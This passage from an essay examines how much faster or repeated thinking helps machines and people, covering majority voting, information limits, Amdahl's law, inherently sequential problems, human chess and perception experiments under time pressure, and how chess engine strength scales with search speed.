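Without a checker, a solver can only compare its own answers, usually by taking the most common one. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, calculates how accurate this method is on questions with two options. If each try at a question is right with probability *q*, a majority of three is right with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to about 65%, but lowers it from 40% to about 35%. As the number of votes grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if *q* is above one half and 0 if *q* is below it.

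Voting removes only random errors. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. The first has a 70% chance of being right on every question, so three votes raise its score to 78% and a thousand raise it to practically 100%. The second always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and always makes the same mistakes on the rest, so voting doesn't change its score. Voting can even lower a score. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on three fifths of the questions and a 40% chance on the others, a single answer is right 70% of the time, but the majority answer from a very large number of votes is right only 60% of the time.

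Liu proposes testing whether votes will help by asking a model each test question only twice. Three votes are sure to beat one on average if pairs of answers with exactly one right are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong.

Voting has reinforced mistakes in practice. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested how well models judge the steps of mathematical solutions. On one question about altered solutions, majority voting cut GPT-OSS 20B's score from 76% to 32%. According to the paper, this happened because voting reinforces a wrong rule when a model applies it consistently.

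Polling several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) presents a simple model in which nine workers normally err independently but sometimes face a shared condition that changes all their error rates. Suppose the shared condition holds in 10% of cases, and each worker errs 80% of the time when it holds and 20% of the time otherwise. A single worker then errs in 26% of cases, and a majority vote of nine errs in 12%. A majority vote of a million still errs in 10%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also finds, in a related model, that some error remains however large the committee grows.

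Studies disagree about how independent different models' errors are. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses agreement among separately trained models in place of a checker, and concludes that success depends above all on their errors being uncorrelated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers, and found that errors were about as strongly correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Part of the difference may come from the tasks. Models that get a mathematics problem wrong can give many different answers, which divides the votes against the correct one, but judges choosing between two options all pick the same option when they are wrong.

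### Missing information and noise

The claim that more thinking cannot help on an information-limited task rests on a theorem, the data-processing inequality. If an answer depends on the truth only through some input, the answer cannot contain more information about the truth than the input does. Processing the input can lose information or make it easier to use, but cannot add any.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, apply this to language models that have no outside sources. Facts about the world shape the trained model, the model produces a transcript of reasoning, and the transcript determines the answer. If *I* is mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another), then

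*I*(truth; answer) ≤ *I*(truth; transcript) ≤ *I*(truth; model).

The result applies to both long chains of thought and repeated sampling. It also implies that, with *m* equally likely answers, the chance of error is at least 1 − (*I*(truth; model) + log 2) / log *m*. A stranger's birthday has 366 possible answers, so a model that has learned nothing about it must have an error rate of at least 88%. The bound is loose here, because the model can only guess and would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

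A blurred photograph of a car's number plate might show one character that could equally well be 8 or B, and another that could equally well be O, D or Q. Six plates then fit the picture, and the best possible guess has a one in six chance of being right, however long one thinks. A second photograph or a list of local cars might settle the matter. The same limit can apply to working out what other people are thinking. If someone decides to resign, tells nobody and behaves exactly as before, colleagues have no evidence to distinguish them from someone who intends to stay.

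But an unclear input may still contain the answer. If a camera moved in a known way while the shutter was open, software can often reconstruct a sharp image from the blurred one, though this takes substantial computation. Zhao and colleagues call a task compute-limited if the information is present and the model has not yet made full use of it. A search tool can make a task compute-limited by supplying facts the model lacked. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on hard research questions rose from 41% to 53% as the model thought longer with a search tool, but stayed flat without one.

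Many estimates contain both error from the input and noise that the thinker adds. If the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent from one try to the next, averaging *n* tries reduces it to σ/√*n*. A thousand tries reduce it by a factor of about 32, and halving what remains would take four thousand tries in total. The input error stays because it is identical in every try. For example, suppose someone guesses a person's height many times from one photograph, the guesses scatter by 6 cm, and lens distortion typically shifts the result by 3 cm. One guess has a typical error of √(36 + 9), or 6.7 cm. The average of a thousand guesses has a typical error of 3.0 cm, almost all of it from the lens.

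### Jobs that speed up only in part

Few jobs consist entirely of thinking. Let *f* be the share of a job's time that can speed up and *n* the factor by which it does. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the part that cannot speed up still takes 1 − *f* and the rest takes *f*/*n*. The overall speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

With *f* = 0.9 and *n* = 1,000, the job runs about 9.9 times faster, and the speedup can't exceed ten times however large *n* is.

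The formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, though Amdahl (1967) made the argument in words, without equations. He was disputing the idea that many processors working together would soon replace the fast single processor. About 40% of the instructions in production programs managed data, and this housekeeping seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but could hardly cut it to a third. Even with unlimited processors for everything else, the machine would run at most five to seven times faster.

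In the formula, *n* can stand for the number of processors or the speed of one. OpenAI's Ultrafast service completed professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. If it wrote at its full 14 times the standard speed throughout, writing had taken about 88% of the original time. Even an infinitely fast model would then have completed the tasks less than nine times as fast. This limit is especially important in research, where a faster model doesn't shorten the time experiments take to run.

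In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), Gustafson replied that hardly anyone buys a bigger machine to run the same job. People enlarge the job, with a finer grid or a longer simulation, until it takes about as long as before. The time spent on start-up, loading and other serial work stays roughly constant while the parallel part grows. If serial work takes a share *s* of the time on a machine with *N* processors, a single processor would need *s* + (1 − *s*)*N* times as long for the same job. With *s* = 10% and *N* = 1,000, this "scaled speed-up" is 900.1. On a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories, three physics simulations achieved speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. Their serial shares on one processor were 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula would have allowed only about 110 to 200 at a fixed job size.

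The two laws are consistent because they describe different jobs. The enlarged job with a speed-up of 900 is 99.99% parallel by Amdahl's measure. Gustafson's reply applies wherever a larger version of the job is useful, as with a weather forecast on a finer grid, but it does not help someone who needs one particular proof by a deadline. Sotala expects digital minds to use extra parallel capacity much as Gustafson described. They might follow more trains of thought at once and consider more in making a decision, even if they could not reach the decision any sooner.

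### Problems that resist splitting

Amdahl's *f* belongs to a particular program, and a cleverer program for the same problem may have a larger *f*. Complexity theory is about which problems can be split up by any program at all. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NC contains those that many processors can solve much faster, in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. The number of processors may grow as a power of the input size.

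Sorting is in NC. Greenlaw and colleagues describe a method that assigns one processor to every pair of items. The processors compare all the pairs at once, then add up the results in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, to count how many others each item exceeds. That count gives the item's place in the sorted list. For 1,000 items, this takes a million processors, one round of comparisons and about ten rounds of addition.

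The circuit value problem seems different. It gives the wiring of a set of logic gates and their inputs, and asks for the final output. A processor can't evaluate a gate until it has the outputs of the gates that feed it, so in a deep circuit most processors would sit idle. The problem is P-complete, which means a fast parallel procedure can translate every problem in P into it. If anyone found an NC algorithm for it, every problem in P would have one. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, and they call P-complete problems inherently sequential. In 1995, Greenlaw and colleagues knew of no proof that any P-complete problem lacks an NC algorithm.

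In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) assume this belief is correct and apply it to machine learning. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, requires more serial computation, and that more parallel computation is not enough. They illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding processors speeds up only the stack.

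The hypothesis would also explain why a chain of thought helps. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers, so one pass cannot follow a chain of dependent steps that grows with the problem. Each token of written reasoning adds serial steps. If this is right, one long chain of thought should beat a vote among many short ones that use the same number of tokens in total, and Liu and colleagues cite results from mathematics tests in which it does.

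The theory supports the hypothesis less firmly for everyday problems. It deals with the hardest cases and with how time grows for very large inputs, so it does not rule out a tenfold gain from a thousand processors on a P-complete problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. They also class school mathematics as inherently serial, because each quantity in a word problem depends on earlier ones. That is true, but such a problem may have only ten steps, and results about unbounded growth are of little use for a problem that short. They note that for problems outside P, the amount of search is a bigger obstacle than the order in which it must be done.

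### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

The table assumes the same total time before and after, except where it gives a time saving.

| Structure of the task | 1,000 times the serial speed | 1,000 copies at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of dependent steps | A chain 1,000 times as long | No longer chain |
| Procedure whose cost grows as the cube of the input | 10 times the input | Up to 10 times, if the work splits |
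| Exhaustive search, six choices per step | 3.9 more levels | About the same |
| Checkable task, 1% chance per independent attempt | Success rises from 1% to above 99.99% | The same |
| Checkable tasks of mixed difficulty, α = 0.5 | Unsolved share falls about 32-fold | The same |
| Checker that passes 1% of wrong answers, 1% chance per attempt | An accepted answer is still right only half the time | The same |
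| Two options and no checker, 60% chance per independent try | A majority is almost surely right | The same |
| Two options and no checker, 40% chance per independent try | A majority is almost surely wrong | The same |
| Estimate with random noise | The thinker's noise falls about 32-fold, input error stays | The same |
| Information-limited task | Nothing beyond what the input supports | Nothing beyond what the input supports |
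| Job in which 90% of the time can speed up | Finishes 9.9 times sooner, or does about 900 times the work | The same, if that 90% splits |

### Predictions for the five families

Unlike the evolutionary ranking, the computational account predicts the shape of a machine's return curve. Most families turn out to contain several different structures.

Calculation is the simplest case because a faster machine only returns the same result sooner. Speed also allows longer or more detailed simulations. In the same amount of time, a machine a thousand times faster can run a simulation up to a thousand times as long, or one with much less than a thousand times the detail.

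Formal reasoning should gain the most new solutions. Proofs and programs with tests can be checked, so a solver that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can nearly always succeed if it is fast enough to make many attempts. Where success depends on looking further ahead, as in chess, each doubling of speed should add about the same small amount of depth. Performance should then improve steadily over many doublings without leveling off abruptly, provided that greater depth keeps improving the choice of move.

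Memory tasks should gain the least from faster thinking. Retrieving a stored fact takes little computation, and more thinking can't retrieve a fact that was never stored. A system might gain a little by reconstructing a half-remembered fact from others it knows, such as working out the order of two events from their causes. Serial speed also adds little to how much a system can hold in mind at once, which depends on storage and parallel capacity.

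Whether extra thinking helps with perception should depend on the task. It should not help a trained network name the object in a clear photograph, or help anyone read a blurred number plate. But some perception involves search. Someone looking for a face in a crowd or a figure hidden in a drawing has to try one interpretation after another, and can recognize the right one on finding it. Some visual prediction also needs long chains of steps. Liu and colleagues point out that a video model that loses track of objects when they leave the frame can work out where they are now only by replaying their movements and collisions since it last saw them. The evolutionary account puts all of these tasks in the family where machines should have the smallest lead, but visual search and long chains of prediction should benefit from speed about as much as chess does.

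Social reasoning also includes both tasks that speed should help with and tasks where it adds little. Inferring an intention that left no trace is limited by information, and most judgments about people can't be checked quickly. A system that asks itself a thousand times about a stranger's motives will mainly become more confident in whatever stereotype it started with. Speed should help with planning a negotiation, which involves searching through possible offers and replies, and with working out what one colleague thinks another knows, which takes several dependent steps. However, the search is only as good as the system's model of the other person.

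Some parts of mathematics, however, should gain less than the rest of formal reasoning. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem was worth proving. Mathematicians often learn only years later that a question or definition was a good one, from what others managed to do with it. A system a thousand times faster could propose a thousand conjectures in the time one used to take and explore the consequences of each, but it would still have no quick, reliable test for choosing among them.

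## Experiments on people given more or less time

Experiments on people, like most of those on machines, have to use extra time as a substitute for extra speed. If the computational account is right, extra time should steadily improve chess moves, help little with recognizing a clear picture, and have mixed effects on judgments about other people.

### Chess at different speeds

Chess suits experiments on thinking time because a clock limits how long players can think and a strong program can measure how much worse each move is than the best one. A difference of 1.0 is equivalent to losing about one pawn.

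Chabris and Hearst (2003) studied six annual tournaments in Monaco, each with 12 leading grandmasters. They compared rapid games, which allowed under half a minute per move on average, with classical games between the same players at about three minutes per move. A program generally marked a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones.

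In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the psychologist Gobet disputed that the 36.5% rise in blunders was a large effect. Gobet argued that if grandmasters owed their strength mainly to searching ahead, cutting their time more than sixfold should have raised blunders by much more. Gobet also objected that the program caught only gross mistakes, while many top games are decided by an accumulation of small ones.

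Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, counted mistakes of every size in classical and blitz chess tournaments that 20 grandmasters played in Wijk aan Zee in 1998 and 1999. Players had three minutes per move in the classical games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. Across 104 pairs of games between the same opponents, the share of moves that were mistakes rose from 20% in classical games to 27% in blitz, and the average mistake grew from 0.98 to 1.45 pawns. The average loss per move nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.38 pawns, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

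The two studies found similar gains, despite the argument over them. If each doubling of time helps by the same proportion, a doubling removed about 11% of the blunders in the Monaco comparison and about 13% of the average loss at Wijk aan Zee. Each study compared only two speeds, so neither can show whether the proportion is constant, but the size of the gains fits the earlier prediction that each doubling should help a little.

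The dispute arises partly because studies measure different things. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, found that results in blitz tournaments, with less than 5% of the normal time, accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings. This shows that the same people tend to be good at both speeds, but not that they play equally well at both, because the ranking would stay the same if everyone got worse by the same amount. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that differences in skill predict results less well as time limits tighten, both on an online server and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow processes such as search matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

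In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) reported that Garry Kasparov's rated skill was only slightly lower when he played several strong opponents simultaneously, which left him far less time for each move. His rating fell from 2750 to 2646, a larger drop than "slightly" suggests. A player with a 100-point advantage should score about 64% against the weaker one, and van Harreveld and colleagues estimated that the drop would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to around tenth.

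### Why the slowest moves are often the worst

Within a game, professional chess players tend to make worse moves when they think longer. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) analyzed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 professional games, comparing each player only with themselves in the same game. In classical chess, players were about two percentage points less likely to find the best move for each extra minute they spent thinking. The pattern also held in rapid and blitz games.

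The most likely reason is that players think longest when a position is hard. Sunde and colleagues adjusted for difficulty by recording how many positions a chess program had to examine and how far the best move stood out from the second best. The negative relation remained, which suggests that some positions are hard for people in ways these measures miss. After adjusting for difficulty and the time spent on the move, players with more time left on the clock tended to make better moves, but the difference was small. Ten more minutes was associated with a chance about 0.8 percentage points higher.

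*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) reports the same pattern in three-minute online games. Players who took longer over a move were more likely to blunder. The blunder rate rose steeply as the clock approached zero, but hardly changed with the time remaining when a player had more than about ten seconds left. A small increase in the share of available moves that were blunders affected the blunder rate more than a large increase in time.

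A return curve has to compare moves in the same position after different amounts of thought, rather than plot move quality against the time players chose to spend. Moxley and colleagues made this comparison in a laboratory experiment described by Vidulich and Tsang. Chess players thought aloud for up to five minutes per position, and the experimenters compared the first move each player mentioned with the move they finally chose. The final moves were better on average, especially in hard positions, and both stronger and weaker players benefited. The stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions and 22% of the time in hard ones.

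*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares models trained to imitate human players with and without access to the clock. When the players were in severe time trouble, moving in 1.2 seconds on average, they lost about 0.15 pawns more per move than the model without the clock did in the same positions. The difference nearly disappeared when the model had access to the clock.

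Vidulich and Tsang examined 11 world championship matches in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. The players spent over six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20 and under two minutes on moves 36 to 40. Their average loss rose as move 40 approached, then fell sharply once they received more time. Moves that took less than a minute were usually better than slow ones, except in the last five moves before the deadline. When they had a choice, the players moved quickly only in positions that needed little thought.

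### Extra time on school tests

*Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley, 2004) tested how extra time per question affects scores on the SAT, an American college admission exam. The researchers removed questions from 30-minute sections during two national sittings, then compared scores on the questions that remained. Cutting a mathematics section from 25 questions to 17, or a verbal section from 35 to 23, gave students about 1.5 times as long per question. Mathematics scores rose by less than 30 points on the 200-to-800 scale, and verbal scores by less than 10.

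The larger gain in mathematics fits the prediction, since verbal questions depend more on knowing words and less on carrying out steps. Higher-scoring students tended to gain more, and those with scores of 400 or below gained nothing. A student who doesn't know how to set up an equation can't use extra minutes to solve it. These figures come from a test with a fairly generous time limit, and the effect would probably be larger on a test that most people fail to finish.

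### Recognizing what is in a picture

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System*, flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked 15 people to respond only if they saw an animal. The viewers were right about 94% of the time, though they had never seen the photographs before. Scalp electrodes picked up a difference in brain activity between animal and non-animal pictures about 150 milliseconds after each one appeared. The typical response came after roughly 445 milliseconds, so the brain had more than the 20 milliseconds of the flash to work. Even so, a longer look could have raised accuracy by only about 6 percentage points.

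Some visual judgments form more slowly. In a common experiment, some dots drift left or right while the rest move at random, and the viewer has to pick the direction. Longer viewing lets the viewer average out the randomness. *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions Even When Viewing Duration Is Dictated by the Environment* (Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen, 2008) describes an experiment in which monkeys were trained on this task and the researchers controlled how long the dots stayed on the screen. The monkeys often settled on an answer when the evidence reached a threshold, sometimes long before the dots disappeared, even though the remaining motion could have helped them.

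With a stopping rule of this kind, a brain that gathered the same evidence twice as fast would reach its threshold in half the time and make about as many mistakes as before. To become more accurate, it would also have to raise the threshold. The evidence for this rule comes from monkeys, but the same logic applies to anyone who stops thinking once they feel sure enough.

*How Hard Are Computer Vision Datasets?* (Mayo et al., 2023) measured how long people needed to see a picture before they could name the object in it, using exposures from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds. People recognized some objects after a brief flash but needed seconds for harder images. The standard image collections tested contained too few of these hard images, which makes perception look faster than it is. However, people move their eyes several times per second, so someone who looks for ten seconds collects much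 more detail than someone who sees a flash. The experiment can't separate the benefit of that extra detail from the benefit of more thinking.

### Judging people at a glance

People form impressions of strangers almost as fast as they recognize animals. In *First Impressions*, Willis and Todorov (2006) showed people photographs of unfamiliar faces for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds and asked for ratings of attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. Ratings after 100 milliseconds correlated highly with ratings from other people who had unlimited time. Longer exposures did not significantly raise the correlation for any of the five traits, but they made people more confident.

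These correlations measure agreement, not accuracy. If everyone distrusts a certain kind of face, hurried and unhurried judges will agree about it whether or not people with such faces are dishonest. The experiment had no record of how the people in the photographs behaved, so it shows only that a first impression forms quickly and that another second hardly changes it.

Studies of "thin slices" (short samples of a person's behavior) do compare judgments with an outside measure. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results in which judges watched someone for under five minutes and predicted an outcome. The average correlation with the outcome was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variance. Judges who saw less than half a minute did about as well as those who saw four or five minutes.

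In a 1993 follow-up, Ambady and Rosenthal showed strangers silent clips of college teachers, each under 30 seconds long. The strangers' ratings predicted the teachers' end-of-semester evaluations from their own students, even when the clips were as short as six seconds. But student evaluations are partly impressions too, so a lively manner could raise both sets of ratings without students learning more.

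When researchers can check quick impressions against the truth, the impressions may turn out to be worth very little. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people, who correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If the visible signs of lying are weak or absent, the task is information-limited.

More time helps when a judgment takes several steps. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed that people work out another person's view by starting from their own and gradually adjusting it. As this account predicts, participants relied more on their own view under time pressure and less when they had an incentive to be accurate. Social judgment therefore seems to include both quick impressions that extra time barely changes and slower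 inferences that become less accurate under time pressure.

### When thinking makes people worse

Putting a memory into words can damage it. In a 1990 experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup than those who did an unrelated task. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. One explanation is that a description such as "brown hair, narrow nose" fits many faces and leads people away from the detailed image they need.

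Alogna and colleagues (2014) organized two large sets of replications across many laboratories. People who described the robber right after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who did a different task. When they described him after a 20-minute delay, shortly before the lineup, the difference was 16 points. The effect is real but smaller than the original study found, and it depends heavily on timing. Both groups were busy for equally long, so the harm came from the kind of thinking they did.

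Evidence is weaker for the claim that people make complicated choices better after distraction than after deliberation. Dijksterhuis (2004) showed people 48 statements about four apartments, each for four seconds. Those who then did a distracting task chose better than those who deliberated. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no such advantage in a replication with 399 participants, and in their review of earlier experiments, the positive results came mainly from small studies.

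### Using human failures to predict those of models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether a chain of thought also harms models on tasks of this kind. They gave several models six tasks on which psychologists had found that verbal thinking hurts people, and had the models either answer directly or reason first. They expected harm mainly on the three tasks where verbal thinking seems to hurt people because of the limits of language. On the other three, people do badly for reasons that need not apply to models, such as having little working memory or no training in logic. The table gives results for GPT-4o, a leading model of the time.

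| Task | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a string of letters follows a hidden grammar | 87.5% correct | 64.4% |
| Matching a face to one of five similar faces | 64.0% correct | 51.2% |
| Learning labels for ten vehicles when a simple rule has exceptions | 2.9 rounds needed | 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting that two statements contradict each other | 53.2% correct | 93.9% |
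| Judging the water level in a tilted cup | 38% correct | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four apartments, when it was clearly best | 80% correct | 87% |

The vehicle task shows how reasoning can mislead. One feature predicted the correct label 80% of the time, while the license plate identified each vehicle exactly. The model received feedback after every guess. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o matched plates to labels and got all ten vehicles right by the second or third round. With a chain of thought, it kept looking for a general rule and still got only about eight out of ten after 15 rounds. When firmly instructed to match the plates, models did as well with reasoning as without it, so the failure came from a poor strategy.

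Reasoning often lowered scores on the first three tasks. All six models did worse at matching faces when they reasoned, though one model's drop could easily have been due to chance. On the grammar task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning. The largest reported drop, 36.3 points, was between GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so differences between the models may explain part of it.

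Liu and colleagues checked whether their choice of tasks mattered by comparing their 50 results with random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of chain of thought and direct answers. None of 100,000 samples showed as large an average decline. The test overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the 50 results as independent, although they come from only six tasks. The paper still gives good evidence that reasoning in words could harm the performance of 2024 models on tasks that are hard to describe. Developers have since trained models to reason in very different ways, and the vehicle result suggests that such training could remove some of the failures.

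### How extra time differs from a faster brain

Experiments with extra time may understate how much real speed would help people on long chains of reasoning, because people given more time also have longer to forget. Someone working through a long line of chess moves has to keep the imagined position in mind, and someone taking a three-hour exam also gets tired. A brain that ran ten times faster would finish while its memories were fresh.

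Most of the chess studies also compare normal time limits with shorter ones. They show how much worse players do when rushed, which is weak evidence about how much better a grandmaster would play with half an hour per move instead of three minutes.

People also adapt their methods to their usual pace of thinking. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) examined about 12.5 million online games and estimated how much a deeper search would improve the choice in each position. In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on moves where deeper search raised the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than on moves where it made no difference. In one-minute games, they spent only 0.67 seconds longer. Stronger players matched their time more closely to the benefit of deeper search. Someone whose brain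 suddenly sped up would at first divide their time using habits suited to the old speed.

In *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) reanalysed the Monaco rapid games with a newer program and added games from 2002 to 2007. Blunders fell from 7.21 per 1,000 moves in the earlier tournaments to 5.84 in the later ones. They thought this was mainly because the World Chess Federation had shortened the time limits of most tournaments from 2000, which forced players to get better at deciding quickly. The average rating of the Monaco players also rose, from 2,634 in 1993 to 2,730 in 2007, but Jeremic and colleagues attributed this to a general rise in ratings.

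## Game programs run at different speeds

Game programs give the cleanest measurements of the value of faster thinking. An experimenter can match a program against an identical copy that has twice as long to think, so only the time differs. Each game has a clear result, and computers can play thousands overnight. Unlike the grandmasters at Monaco, a program doesn't get tired or bring habits from slower games.

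The Elo rating system puts the results on one scale. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a player rated 400 points above an opponent should have odds of 10 to 1. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player *d* points ahead should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game on average, which is 0.76 for a lead of 200 points. Predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them.

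### How a chess program chooses a move

A chess program tries its own moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. At the end of each sequence of moves, it applies an evaluation function, which estimates who is winning. It then works backward, assuming each side picks its best option. The program searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out, so it searches deeper when it has more time.

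The FAQ of the Stockfish project, which develops a leading free chess engine, estimates that a full search would get only eight or ten half-moves deep, even at millions of positions per second. Stockfish goes much deeper by dropping lines that look bad and searching doubtful ones less thoroughly. In deep searches, version 15.1 considers an average of about 1.5 moves per level. At that rate, doubling the speed adds about 1.7 levels, compared with 0.4 if the program considered six moves per level. Because it searches selectively, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a full search would have found.

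### What each doubling adds

Ken Thompson ran the first experiment of this kind in 1982 with Belle, then the world computer champion. Each extra half-move of depth added about 246 rating points, with no sign of leveling off. Heinz (2000) reviewed this and six later experiments in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*. Two of the later experiments varied time or speed instead of depth. TechMate gained 156 points per doubling on average in 1988, and Zugzwang gained 109 per doubling over nine doublings in 1994.

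Heinz argued that none of these experiments could show whether the gains were shrinking, because the matches were too short. Thompson's had only 20 games each. By Heinz's formula, a 75% score over 20 games is consistent with a lead of about 40 to 480 points. Heinz therefore had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at depths of 5 to 12 half-moves. The results showed diminishing returns with 95% confidence. As depth increased, the deeper-searching copy won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same.

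A later thread on the TalkChess forum, *Doubling of time control*, also shows smaller gains at higher speeds. It lists the ratings of one engine at speeds up to 256 times its slowest. The first doubling added 144 points and the eighth added 51.

The Stockfish project's test results, collected in *Useful data*, also compare serial speed with parallel capacity. In an older test with one-minute games, a copy of Stockfish with eight times as long to think gained 218 points, or 73 per doubling. A copy that ran eight search threads at once for the normal time gained 179. If each doubling is worth 73 points, the eight threads gave the same gain as about 5.5 times the thinking time, so chess search can be split across threads efficiently, though not perfectly.

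### Draws and the limit of perfect play

Part of the apparent decline comes from the rating scale. When two strong engines start from a balanced opening, the game nearly always ends in a draw, and draws pull the score toward 50%. In an example from Stockfish's FAQ, one engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It is clearly stronger, but its 58.5% score corresponds to a lead of only 60 rating points. The release notes for Stockfish 18 (2026) report a gain of up to 46 points over version 17, although the new version won four times as many pairs of games as it lost.

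Testers can reduce draws by starting games from positions that favor one side and having each engine play both sides. In one-minute games, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 72 points from balanced openings and by 164 from unbalanced ones.

The project therefore also measures how much extra time the weaker engine needs to match the stronger one, which doesn't depend on how ratings treat draws. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 in ten-second games, and an estimated 16 times as much in one-minute games.

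The same tests show that the diminishing returns are real. With unbalanced openings, Stockfish 14 recovered about 61 points per doubling of its time in ten-second games, but only 39 in one-minute games. With balanced openings, it recovered about 21 points per doubling in the one-minute games.

In the TalkChess thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) estimated that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 Elo points but now gives top engines almost nothing. The one-minute tests don't support so steep a fall, though they used an engine several versions old. Others in the thread replied that the gain has to shrink in any game once a program plays almost perfectly, because perfect play can't be improved. The small gain may therefore reflect how well engines already play chess rather than a general limit on the benefits of faster thinking. Blass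 suggested that engines might gain more from speed on a larger board or under rules without draws.

### Deep Blue and the price of speed

In May 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the machine could evaluate 200 million positions per second. That is 36 billion in the three minutes a tournament player has for an average move.

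Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996, but the rematch doesn't show how much speed alone helped. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, told AI Business in *25 Years Ago Today* that the team had made it twice as fast and also given it much more knowledge of what makes a position good or bad. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Hsu, who led the chip design, described speed as important but secondary.

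The team's planning figure was 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). That is about 60 points per doubling, which gives the faster machine an expected score of 58.5% against the slower one. The same paper finds that, across chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times as much computing power goes with a rating 242 points higher. But programmers also found better methods over those years, which probably account for some of that gain.

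Moravec attributed the rise of chess machines to a few good ideas, better scoring of positions, stored openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. But Deep Blue's hardware is a poor basis for his estimate that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, because the computing power needed to beat a champion depends on the software. To reach a nominal depth of 49 half-moves, Stockfish 10 must examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17. With better software, a much slower machine could have beaten Kasparov, and the same reasoning would then have produced an estimate far below a thirtieth.

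### Training as a substitute for search

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, made another kind of search famous, called Monte Carlo tree search. Its successor AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. A neural network suggests promising moves in each position and estimates who will win. The search then explores those moves, concentrating on the ones that keep turning out well but also testing some it has rarely tried. During training, the network learns to predict the search's choices, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

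Such a program can also play its network's first choice without any search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small chess program of this type for two and a half days and rated it against Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
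| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

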